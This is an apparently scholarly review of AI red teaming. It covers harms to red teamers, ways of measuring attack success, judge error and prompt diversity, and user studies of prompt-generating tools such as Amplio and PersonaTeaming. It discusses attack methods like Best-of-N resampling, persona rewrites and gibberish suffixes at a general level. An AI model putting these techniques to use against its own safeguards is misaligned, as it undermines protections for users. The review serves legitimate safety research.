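With so little data on red teamers, researchers have looked to studies of other jobs. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming is "interactional labor", because the worker helps create the disturbing material, and that creating it can do more harm than looking at it. They cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than those who had not, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety.

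Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can harm the people who do it, even though they know they aren't hurting anyone. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress despite knowing that the learner was not real. The reaction was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text, which is the condition most like testing a chatbot. This makes the argument plausible, but a stress response during an experiment does not show lasting psychological harm.

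Pendse and colleagues also draw on the experience of actors, some of whom have confused a character's thoughts with their own. Drama teachers use "de-roling" exercises to help actors separate themselves from a character after playing it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could do something similar, such as using a separate computer profile for adversarial work. Other proposals include varied assignments, paid peer supporters, and an organisation that negotiates working conditions across companies. Some evidence for peer support comes from moderators, among whom talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures helps red teamers.

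The paper goes further than its evidence when it lists poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance as effects that *AURA* found in red teamers. *AURA* reports them for content workers in general. Pendse and colleagues also quote a respondent's remark about "scarring" their brain for money alongside the finding about skilled red teamers, but the respondent's role is unknown.

Gillespie and colleagues say more explicitly that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and that their own essay does not rest on a particular empirical study. The most useful part of their essay explains why support may fail to reach people. An employee may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and a confidentiality agreement can stop workers from talking about their conditions. Monitoring workers' moods may become surveillance, and it creates a record that increases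 the employer's legal liability if the results are bad. They also criticise organisers who have called red-teaming events safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people who need help may not ask for it.

These three papers are not independent evidence. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author on all of them, and both position papers rely on *AURA* and on a newspaper essay by two people who had done red teaming. The concern may well be right, but the evidence about professionals comes from a small number of accounts.

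*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of the task itself. The researchers recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in hiring and dating, and asked them to draw out a language model's bias against people like themselves. Before and after the session, participants filled in standard scales of mood, self-esteem and feelings about their group. The researchers found that the task had psychological downsides, including stress and negative thoughts about the group, but also gave participants a stronger sense of agency. The team had turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma for their safety, so the results may understate the risk to more vulnerable people. The participants were not professionals, and the study covered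 only one session of about two hours, so it can't establish the effects of doing such work for months.

### Protections for Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's 2022 project is an early example of a developer planning for these risks. Before collecting data, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on user safety at large technology companies. On their advice, the team warned workers, let them avoid any subject, and encouraged them to take breaks, go for walks, limit their hours of exposure and alternate red teaming with less harmful tasks.

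Workers who reviewed other people's attacks had the strongest protections. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the research staff. Anthropic paid them by the hour, at a rate of at least $20, because its advisers had warned that quotas add to the stress of viewing harmful content, though most of the people who wrote the attacks earned a fixed sum for every five conversations.

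Reviewers could also take a well-being survey, in which they rated how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Nervous | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

The low scores for shame and fear are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people. The respondents were freelancers who could skip upsetting conversations, and they received the survey through a channel they shared with the staff who gave them work. Anyone who disliked the task had little reason to stay and answer. Ganguli and colleagues say that the attack writers enjoyed their task too, but they publish ratings only for reviewers. The survey therefore provides little evidence about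 how the work affects people who attack models for a living.

Anthropic considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking, partly because reviewers had to read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. Pendse and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that creating the material is worse than viewing it. Both could be right, because an attacker who chooses the topic has more control than a reviewer but may also feel more responsible for the result. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare people who write attacks with people who only read them, using the same material and the same freedom to stop.

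### How strain and quotas could affect the data

If red teamers avoid subjects that upset them, the test set will contain fewer prompts on those subjects. The Anthropic data are consistent with this. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common tags, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common. But workers may have tried the most obvious insults first, or followed the suggested topics, and the transcripts don't record which topics they avoided. Letting workers avoid a topic is still a sensible protection, and a developer that does so can check for gaps afterwards and ask willing specialists to fill them.

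Self-censorship could also affect how red teamers word their prompts. Those who are reluctant to make a harmful request in the first person might attribute it to a fictional character, which would leave the dataset with too few direct requests.

The evidence about quotas is somewhat better, because Ganguli and colleagues attribute their crowdworkers' fill-in-the-blank attacks to piece-rate pay. The explanation is convincing, though they did not compare piece rates with another payment scheme. Hourly pay removes the incentive to submit near-copies, but not all pressure. Many of the content workers in *AURA* felt they had to work long hours because managers measured their productivity by time or by how much content they reviewed. They were more receptive to measures that also accounted for the content's severity.

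Strain may also make red teamers less inventive. Pendse and colleagues cite research from other settings in which persistent, uncontrollable stress limited creativity. They suggest that better mental health support could lead to more original attacks, but leave the question to future studies. Long exposure to harmful material could also affect how people label responses. One content worker in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to such material can cloud judgment. A hardened red teamer might rate a serious response as mild, although no study has tested whether this happens.

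### Whether automation would help

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) describe three arguments for automation: it could spare people any harm from writing and reading harmful text, programs are cheaper and faster, and a standard method can work across many AI systems. They accept these benefits but argue that automation designed mainly to save labour can damage the skills it depends on.

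Zhang and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation. Platforms automated moderation partly to cut costs, and the moderators who remained had to keep up with a faster process without more support. They also had to check acceptable posts that automatic filters had flagged, including some on LGBTQ+ issues. The researchers argue that portraying moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to replace their work instead of improving their conditions. They fear that red teamers could likewise lose their standing and their say in how testing is done.

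Automating the easier work also risks leaving people with the worst of it. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this trend in data work, where people increasingly handle complex and sensitive material as routine labelling becomes automated. Building the automated tools can also expose people to harmful content. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed found labelling such content mentally exhausting, and said the purpose of the work was to provide training data for automated labelling tools.

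Zhang and colleagues want automation to support red teamers' expertise. For example, a program could write variations on an expert's prompt, or turn a realistic image into a drawing so a tester can identify the harm without seeing it in full detail. Training material could start mild and become more severe, so new staff learn what they can tolerate.

This case against full automation is also an argument by analogy. The paper does not measure whether red teamers who use automated tools lose skill or sleep better. Its warning is strongest where people still judge the output, because a program that writes the prompts then spares them only part of the exposure. If another program also judges the output, people could avoid most of the material, but someone would still have to check its judgments. The workers interviewed for *AURA* in 2023 were not worried about losing their jobs to automation,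 and some welcomed tools that would reduce what they had to see. Red teamers were more concerned about their growing workload, and one said their team was "always overbooked".

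## How output, success, diversity and creativity are measured

Researchers can compare red teamers, tools or attack methods using several measures, and two measures of the same session can give opposite rankings.

### Counting output

Throughput is the number of usable adversarial prompts, or of distinct failures, that someone produces per unit of working time. In practice, researchers count several things. In *Exploring Empty Spaces*, Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 18 red teamers at Apple try Amplio, a tool that proposes new prompts based on existing ones. They counted the sentences each person generated and removed, the rounds of generation (one per button press) and the number of different seed prompts. They concede in a footnote that the sentence totals were somewhat arbitrary, because users set a slider for how many sentences to generate, and moving it from 5 to 10 would double their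 output with no extra work.

Suppose two red teamers, Ana and Ben, each work for two hours. Ana picks two seeds and has a program write 15 rewordings at a time. Ben tries more seeds and asks for only a few rewordings of each.

| Count per hour | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts produced | 60 | 20 |
| Prompts kept after review | 33 | 15 |
| Generation rounds | 4 | 7 |
| Distinct seeds used | 1 | 4 |
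| Distinct failures found | 2 | 3 |

Ana is ahead on the first two counts and Ben on the other three. The number of distinct failures found is the count closest to the purpose of the work, but it depends on what "distinct" means. Ben found six failures in two hours. If a reviewer decides that four of them are the same fault in different words, his count falls to three, or 1.5 per hour, which puts Ana ahead. The count also depends on the target model, since both of them would find fewer failures in a more robust one.

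*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines *discovery rate* as unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, and reports that its program's rate was 3.9 times that of manual red teaming by experts. But that ratio is the program's 47 finds divided by the experts' 12, with both sides allowed the same number of queries rather than the same amount of time. The program needs about 0.3 seconds to write a prompt and a person may need minutes, so an hourly comparison would probably give a much larger ratio. It would also have to include the hours people spent choosing the program's seeds and checking its finds.

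Searching for longer brings diminishing returns. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the program found 47 vulnerabilities, or 4.7 per 100 prompts. Without the limit it found 52, but its reported efficiency fell to 1.1 per 100 prompts, which implies that it used more than 4,000. A method will therefore tend to look more efficient in a short session than in a long one.

### What counts as an attempt

The attack success rate (ASR) can change a great deal depending on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a red teamer has ten goals, such as getting a model to reveal a private address. She holds five conversations for each goal and sends four messages in each, for a total of 50 conversations and 200 messages. Twelve messages get a harmful answer, and they come from nine conversations about four of the goals. The ASR is 6% per message, 18% per conversation and 40% per goal.

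- Per message, the ASR is 12/200, or 6%.
- Per conversation, it is 9/50, or 18%.
- Per goal, it is 4/10, or 40%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals, despite the word "attack" in the name. Researchers can raise such a rate just by trying more often. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is:

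1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 392 attempts give a 98% chance.

Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival method on a version of Llama 2. Their attack generated 392 answers per goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and they counted the goal as met if the most promising answer was harmful. The rival method generated only one answer per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

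Two methods with the same single-attempt success rate can differ greatly after repeated attempts. Suppose 20 prompts out of 100 always work and the other 80 never do. One attempt at each gives an ASR of 20%, and so do 50 attempts at each. If instead every prompt works 20% of the time, one attempt at each still gives about 20%, but 50 attempts give nearly 100%. Similarly, when Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose, while the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings.

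They also tested how often repetition alone succeeds by sending Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests with no attack technique, 50 times each, with the model set to give very random responses. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, most of the elaborate attack methods scored below 60% on this model, and the best scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result is a good reason to give a red teamer and a program the same number of attempts per goal before comparing them.

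Other definitions change the denominator. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports an "iteration ASR", the share of generation rounds with at least one success, which will tend to rise if each round contains more prompts. *AutoRed* filtered its prompts before the final test, using a model trained to predict how many of six small target models each prompt would defeat. Its two published sets contain only prompts with predicted scores of 5 or 6. Their ASR describes the program's best output, so comparing it with the ASR of unfiltered human prompts would be unfair to the humans.

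A high ASR can also mean that the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one asking how creators of adult content manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that gave sensible answers to the two acceptable prompts would still appear unsafe.

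### How the judge's errors enter the figure

Two error rates determine how far a reported ASR is likely to be from the truth. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

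If a model fails on 2% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of harmless responses, the expected measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%. This is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. That share grows as models get safer, because there are fewer real failures and more harmless responses to flag by mistake.

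If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

However, the judge's error rates have to be measured on the same models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. The first model would appear less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

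*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors using 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. People rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges did little better than chance on average. The paper proposes correcting the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. An ASR of 60% with a precision of 0.5 becomes 30%. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts at one request, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless response. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

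The "coin flip" result applies only to responses that another automated judge had already flagged, a filter that removed most of the obvious refusals and left harder cases. Because the raters saw no other responses, the study can't show how many failures that judge missed, so its correction can only lower an ASR. The paper's counts also imply that 22% of the rated responses were harmful, but it gives the percentage as 78%. Its finding about using several judges is still a useful warning, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

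### Measuring diversity

The usual diversity score is based on BLEU, a measure of how many of the words in one text also appear in others. *Self-BLEU* applies it within a set of prompts. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for a set *V*, which in words is:

Self-BLEU(*V*) = the average, over every prompt *t* in *V*, of BLEU(*t*, all the other prompts in *V*)

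diversity score = 1 − Self-BLEU(*V*)

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains that Self-BLEU is 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones. Subtracting it from 1 therefore gives a score that rises with variety. Deng and colleagues compare only single words. Other versions also compare runs of several words, and give different scores for the same set of texts.

Here is the single-word calculation for three harmless prompts:

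1. How do I bake bread?
2. How do I make bread?
3. Where can I buy flour?

Four of the five words in the first prompt ("how", "do", "I" and "bread") appear in the others, so it scores 0.8, as does the second prompt. The third shares only "I" and scores 0.2. Self-BLEU is the average of these scores, 0.6, so the diversity score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. BLEU also penalizes short texts, but the penalty doesn't apply here because all three prompts are the same length.

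Replacing the second prompt with "What steps produce homemade loaves?" lowers Self-BLEU to (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13 and raises the diversity score from 0.4 to 0.87, because the new prompt shares no words with the others, and the first and third share only "I". The set still contains two requests for a bread recipe and one about buying flour. A red teamer could raise the score of an adversarial set in the same way without testing any new risk. Conversely, "How do I repair a bicycle?", "How do I repair a boiler?" and "How do I repair a marriage?" have a diversity score of only 0.17, despite covering very different subjects.

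The size of the set also affects the score, because each prompt in a larger set has more texts to overlap with. To compare sets of different sizes, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* draws 100 random samples of equal size from each set and averages their scores. Prompt length can also distort comparisons, so *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds two measures of variety across the whole collection that it describes as less sensitive to length.

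A second approach compares meanings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The distance between two embeddings is often 1 minus their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. For a whole set:

average embedding distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose the two bread recipes are 0.1 apart, and the flour question is 0.6 from one and 0.7 from the other. The average distance is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.47. Rewording a recipe request should barely change this average, so it is harder to inflate by paraphrasing. But Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that neither word overlap nor embedding distance necessarily reflects real differences between attacks. For example, applying the same trick to two unrelated subjects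 produces prompts that are far apart.

Deng and colleagues use embeddings to compare the changes that made prompts succeed. For each successful prompt, they subtract the embedding of either its seed or the nearest unsuccessful prompt, then average the distances between the resulting vectors. The scores, called "Distance Seed" and "Distance Nearest", measure how much the changes differ from one another, not how far prompts moved from their starting points. If every prompt moved far from its seed but in exactly the same way, Distance Seed would be zero.

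*Coverage* is the most direct check on whether a set tests different risks:

coverage = categories with at least one failure ÷ all categories

Wei and colleagues use six categories and count a category as covered when its highest vulnerability score passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues use a grid that crosses risk categories with attack styles such as slang and role play. For example, in a grid of five risks and four styles, failures in nine of the 20 cells give 45% coverage. But if those nine cells include every risk, coverage of the risks alone is 100%.

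Measuring coverage can reveal gaps that counting failures would miss. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover the categories, their program found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, but all 44 came from only two of the six categories. However, a single failure is enough to cover a category, and an unexpected kind of harm may not fit any category.

### Reading success and diversity together

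A set of prompts can have a high attack success rate (ASR) and low diversity, or the reverse. For example, a hundred copies of a prompt that always works have an ASR of 100% and a diversity score of 0, while a hundred unrelated questions about gardening have high diversity and an ASR of about 0. Automated red teaming produces milder versions of both. According to Wang and colleagues, a language model that is only instructed to write attacks produces varied prompts that seldom work, while training it with rewards makes the attacks more successful but very similar.

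*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) found that covering many categories doesn't guarantee varied prompts. Its program keeps effective prompts in an archive divided into categories, but the categories overlap, so one prompt can fit several of them. Without a similarity filter, near-copies of highly effective prompts spread across the archive. The filter discarded about 24% of new variants and preserved the variety of wording.

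One fair way to compare methods is to hold one measure constant. *DiveR-CT* compares methods at three levels of attack success rate (ASR). It does not rank a method with a far lower ASR alongside the others, although that method's prompts more closely resembled a manually curated dataset. Another way is to report both ASR and diversity. Deng and colleagues did this and found that two fixed expert personas raised ASR but slightly reduced diversity.

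Even then, the two numbers can be misleading if the successes and the diversity come from different prompts. For example, a set with 50 copies of one working prompt and 50 varied prompts that the model refuses has an ASR of 50% and appears fairly diverse, but it contains only one kind of failure. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* avoids this by calculating diversity only for the prompts that succeeded.

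### Severity, realism and reproducibility

Neither attack success rate (ASR) nor diversity measures the severity of harm, so an insult and a working piece of malware each count as one success. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a response could cause.

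Attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how realistic an attack is. Some automated attacks add strings of meaningless characters that no ordinary user would type. A determined attacker might, so whether such a failure is realistic depends on whom the developer is worried about. A red teamer who writes what a distressed teenager might ask may have a lower ASR but find a more important problem.

Wei and colleagues have experts score each validated vulnerability from 1 to 10 on four properties. Severity (*S*) is the potential harm, breadth (*B*) is how easily similar prompts trigger it, novelty (*N*) is how unusual it is compared with published failures, and reproducibility (*R*) is how consistently it recurs. They combine the four as follows:

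composite score = 0.4*S* + 0.2*B* + 0.2*N* + 0.2*R*

A vulnerability counts as "high-severity" if its composite score is at least 7, which is misleading. A failure with the maximum severity of 10 and 4s on the other three scores gets 6.4 and misses the threshold, while one with a severity of 5 and 9s on the other three gets 7.4 and passes. The four separate scores are a better guide to what to fix first.

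Reproducibility is measured as the share of independent trials in which a vulnerability recurs. If a prompt causes the same failure in eight out of ten trials, the rate is 80%. A low rate can still matter for a widely used model. A failure that occurs in 1% of answers would occur about 10,000 times if people sent that request a million times.

### Novelty and creativity

A set can be diverse without containing anything new, for example if someone compiles it from ten published collections. Novelty therefore needs an outside comparison. Wei and colleagues measure distance from known seeds and the patterns in public benchmarks. One simple formula of this kind is:

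novelty of a prompt = its distance from the nearest known prompt

If a new prompt's embedding is 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2 away from those of three known prompts, its novelty is 0.2, the distance to the nearest one. Prompts derived from seeds often score low. *AutoRed* plotted the embeddings of prompts from several automated methods and found that these prompts overlapped heavily with the seeds. A novelty score also depends on which prompts the researcher already knows. A trick that has circulated for months in a private chat group will look new to a researcher who has only public benchmarks.

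Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with fitness for purpose. By this definition, a prompt of random characters is not creative because it has no use, and neither is a famous attack that still works, because it is not new. For a red teamer, a prompt might be fit for purpose if it makes the model fail in a way the brief covers. For someone building a test set, a prompt that today's models refuse may also be fit for purpose if it represents a realistic threat that future models should resist.

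Researchers can measure creativity indirectly in several ways. The easiest is to ask participants to rate their own prompts. Yeh and colleagues asked about relevance, quality and three kinds of diversity, which covers part of fitness but not novelty. Participants may also rate a prompt highly because they enjoyed writing it, and they can't know whether hundreds of other people have written something similar.

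Interviews give more detail about how people work. One Amplio user said that two of its methods were "more fun to use" and helped users think more creatively. This is evidence about the experience of using the tool, not about how creative the prompts are, because a person can feel inventive while writing an ordinary prompt. Surprise is also a limited measure of creativity, because an idea that is new to one red teamer may be routine to another.

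Measuring a prompt's distance from known prompts doesn't depend on the participant's opinion, but it captures only novelty. Nonsense can score very well, and the measure can miss a clever attack that changes two words of a familiar prompt and gets a completely different response. Combining distance with attack success rate (ASR) helps with both problems, but it still doesn't measure realism or relevance to the brief.

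Blind ratings by experts come closest to covering the full definition of creativity. Several experienced red teamers would score prompts for novelty and fitness separately, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. This is slow and expensive, and the raters' knowledge limits what they can recognise as new. Raters may also disagree, as reviewers did when judging whether attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study had succeeded, so a study would need to report how often they agreed. Showing raters the prompt before the model's response would help, because a spectacular response can make a routine prompt look ingenious.

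## User studies of red teamers working with prompt-writing tools

Two research teams with members at Apple have watched red teamers use tools that draft adversarial prompts. Both tools rely on *human-in-the-loop generation*, in which a program proposes prompts and a person steers, edits and selects them. Yeh and colleagues tested Amplio with 18 professional red teamers, all full-time Apple employees. The four interview studies combined included fewer professional red teamers. Deng and colleagues tested PersonaTeaming Playground with 11 industry practitioners whose current work included evaluating and red teaming generative AI.

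In these studies, researchers logged what red teamers did instead of asking them about it later. However, a language model wrote most of the prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the output to credit to the red teamers, or how quickly and inventively professionals work.

### How Amplio makes new prompts

Before building Amplio, Yeh and colleagues interviewed 12 Apple employees who expand datasets for training and testing models. Five said one of the hardest parts was working out what a dataset lacked. Writing examples by hand took a long time, while language models were fast but tended to repeat the same sentence structure. One interviewee called their output "very cookie cutter".

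Amplio shows a dataset as a map, with a point for each prompt and prompts of similar meaning close together. To draw the map, the tool converts each prompt to an embedding of 768 numbers and reduces it to two dimensions. A gap on the map suggests a subject that the dataset barely covers. The user clicks a point to choose a seed prompt, picks one of three methods for varying it, and sets a slider to generate up to ten new sentences at a time.

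In the first method, the user strengthens or weakens certain ideas in the seed. The list of ideas comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active items in a long list. Yeh and colleagues trained one on 2.8 million prompts and snippets of conversation, and it learned 10,000 items, which they call concepts. Each concept is a direction in the space of embeddings. A language model labelled it by describing what the texts that activated it most had in common. For each seed, Amplio lists the ten most active concepts and some related ones, and the user gives the chosen concepts weights between −1 and 1. The tool then calculates:

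new embedding = seed embedding + sum of (weight × concept direction)

If embeddings had only two numbers, adding a concept pointing along (1, 0) with a weight of 0.5 to a seed at (0.6, 0.8) would give (1.1, 0.8). Amplio would then rescale the result to a length of 1, making it about (0.81, 0.59).

A program called Vec2Text then turns the new embedding back into words. Its sentences can be incomplete or garbled, so the language model GPT-4o mini repairs them and writes variations if the user wants more than one. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers started with the title of a paper about using cards to explore the ethics of AI. They weakened the concept of ethics and added a concept covering cardinals, religious figures and sports teams. Amplio produced a title beginning "Cardinal Cards".

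The second method, interpolation, blends the seed with another sentence. The user draws an arrow on the map from one to the other, or types in a second sentence, and Amplio moves between their embeddings in equal steps:

new embedding = seed embedding + α × (second embedding − seed embedding)

If the user wants three new sentences, α takes the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first new sentence should be close to the seed and the last close to the second sentence. Vec2Text and GPT-4o mini again turn the embeddings into text.

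The third method is ordinary prompting. The user tells GPT-4o mini how to change the seed, for example by adding slang or asking for more detail, or picks an instruction that Amplio suggests for that seed. A batch of ten sentences takes about six seconds with this method and about eight with each of the others.

### What 18 red teamers did with Amplio

Each session took about an hour over a video call. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts at random from a dataset published by Anthropic and gave participants about five minutes to explore them. The participants' task was to make the set more diverse, to help red teamers get past models' safeguards. Participants used each method for about eight minutes after seeing a demonstration on sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers varied the order of the methods between participants so that the order wouldn't favor any method. Participants thought aloud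 while they worked, and software recorded their actions.

Together they generated 1,218 sentences in 219 rounds. The table gives averages per person.

| Method | Sentences | Rounds | Different seeds | Sentences per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model prompting | 26.61 | 4.78 | 3.28 | 5.6 |
| Concepts | 21.94 | 4.11 | 3.11 | 5.3 |
| Interpolation | 19.11 | 3.28 | 2.44 | 5.8 |
| All methods | 67.67 | 12.17 | 7 | 5.6 |

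The seeds for the three methods add up to more than seven because everyone tried at least one seed with more than one method. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant. Batches were about the same size with each method, so people got more sentences from language-model prompting mainly because they ran more rounds.

Participants rated the tool an average of 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.78 for whether they would use it again. Of the 18 participants, 14 ranked language-model prompting as the most useful method, 14 ranked interpolation second, and 10 ranked concepts last. Four said they might have preferred prompting because they already knew language models well. The ratings may also be inflated because the tool's developers worked at the same company as the participants and had just shown them how to use it.

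When using language-model prompting, one participant found the sentence structure "pretty repetitive", a weakness people had also described in the earlier interviews. GPT-4o mini's own safeguards made it refuse to help six participants write a prompt. Such refusals could distort a test set, because the subjects a model refuses to write about may be the ones where a safety test most needs prompts. A red teamer could write those prompts by hand, but would have to notice which ones were missing.

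Seven participants said that interpolation sometimes produced something other than what they wanted. One tried to blend a request for stolen credit card numbers with a question about Donald Trump, and Amplio just placed the two questions side by side. Five did not know which second sentence to choose. When using concepts, six found ideas in the output that they had not asked for. For example, one participant's prompt about spying on a girlfriend became a question about watching people's "phones and knees".

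### How fast they worked

Participants had about 24 minutes with the three methods and removed an average of 3.28 sentences each, or about 8 per hour.

- Sentences generated: 67.67 ÷ 24 × 60 = 169 per hour
- Sentences kept: (67.67 − 3.28) ÷ 24 × 60 = 161 per hour
- Rounds of generation: 12.17 ÷ 24 × 60 = 30 per hour

The first two rates depend heavily on the slider. If everyone had set it to ten, the same 12 or so rounds would have produced about 122 sentences, or 304 per hour. Setting it to one would have produced 12, or 30 per hour. In either case, the red teamers would have chosen the same number of seeds and given the same number of instructions, although reading a larger batch takes longer.

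The number of rounds better reflects how much work participants did. The software needed less than two minutes in total to generate twelve batches, so participants spent the other 22 minutes exploring the map, choosing what to change, reading the results and talking to the researchers. They started a new batch about every two minutes. Experienced users might be faster, since these participants were learning three unfamiliar methods and explaining their choices aloud.

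Throughput should count only usable prompts, and the study does not establish how many there were. Participants removed an average of 3.28 of 67.67 sentences, or about 5%, which suggests that nearly all were good enough to keep. However, they had only eight minutes per method and a goal of increasing diversity, so they had little reason to delete bad sentences. One participant estimated that the results from interpolation and concepts were only "20 to 50% relevant". If that were true for everyone, 21 to 33 of the 41 sentences that the average participant generated with those methods would have been irrelevant. One person's impression is a poor basis for correcting the total, but the figure of 161 per hour is best understood as an upper limit.

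Yeh and colleagues did not run the new prompts on a target model, so nobody knows how many of the 1,218 sentences, if any, would make a model misbehave, or whether they would work better or worse than the seeds. One participant asked for a way to "try" the attacks on the model they wanted to test, and the researchers list this as a future improvement.

Another participant said that their department closely tracked how long each sentence took to write, and wanted Amplio to display the average. In the study, that average was about 21 seconds. A red teamer under pressure to lower that average could move the slider to ten and keep everything, much as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers filled in the same template repeatedly.

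### How creative the results were

According to the paper's abstract, Amplio let red teamers expand data "quickly and creatively". The evidence for creativity is mostly participants' own comments. One said that after hours of red teaming "the creativity just does not flow", and expected Amplio to help. Four were pleasantly surprised by interpolation. In one of the more promising uses, a participant interpolated between opposing opinions about a politician to get statements of varying strength. A test set needs such borderline cases because a model that refuses an extreme request may still mishandle a milder one.

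Participants took most of their ideas from Amplio's suggestions. All 18 used at least one suggested instruction for the language model, and only eight wrote one of their own. Fifteen used only the concepts the tool listed, without searching for others, and 16 relied on its suggestions for a second sentence. Choosing well from a list is a narrower skill than inventing an attack. The concepts may also have steered participants towards familiar material, since Yeh and colleagues trained the autoencoder on published datasets, including the one that supplied the 1,000 seeds.

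A surprising prompt can also be useless for red teaming. One participant blended a question about state income taxes with one about getting a dog drunk. Amplio returned a muddled question about whether someone who doesn't know how to get a dog drunk should first learn about responsible pet care. The participant enjoyed mixing topics, but any model could answer that question safely. The prompt may have been new, but it would score poorly for creativity because it was not useful for red teaming.

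Yeh and colleagues cite participants' own ratings and a map in which new sentences fill different gaps as evidence that the prompts were diverse. They don't report a word-overlap or embedding-based diversity score for the set before and after the new sentences were added, although Amplio had already calculated an embedding for every sentence. As the researchers acknowledge, compressing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances, so a gap on the map may not exist in the data. Participants also started from different seeds, so their prompts would probably have appeared in different places on the map even if the tool had added little variety.

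Some participants wanted kinds of variety that Amplio did not specifically support, such as emojis, profanity and regional dialects, which Yeh and colleagues describe as core requirements in real red teaming. Others wanted to use their employer's own list of harm categories instead of labels that a language model had assigned.

The study had no unaided condition. Several participants compared Amplio favourably with their current methods, which one described as opening data files and trying to "hack together whatever we can". Their opinion is reasonable given their experience, but Yeh and colleagues did not observe anyone using those methods. One participant expected the tool to be most useful when creativity runs out after hours of work, which a one-hour session could not test.

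### Writing prompts through a persona

In PersonaTeaming Playground, the red teamer describes a person instead of adjusting concepts. The description, called a *persona*, can cover the person's job, background, habits and motives. A language model rewrites seed prompts as that person might phrase them. The red teamer can edit the new prompts, ask for suggested changes, or revise the persona and try again.

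The study had three parts, which all participants completed in the same order. Participants first spent about ten minutes rewriting three supplied seed prompts by hand. For the next ten minutes they used a program that rewrote prompts according to risk categories and attack styles taken from *Rainbow Teaming*. They then worked with personas for about 30 minutes, followed by an interview. Unlike the Amplio participants, they tried their prompts on a model and could see whether it complied.

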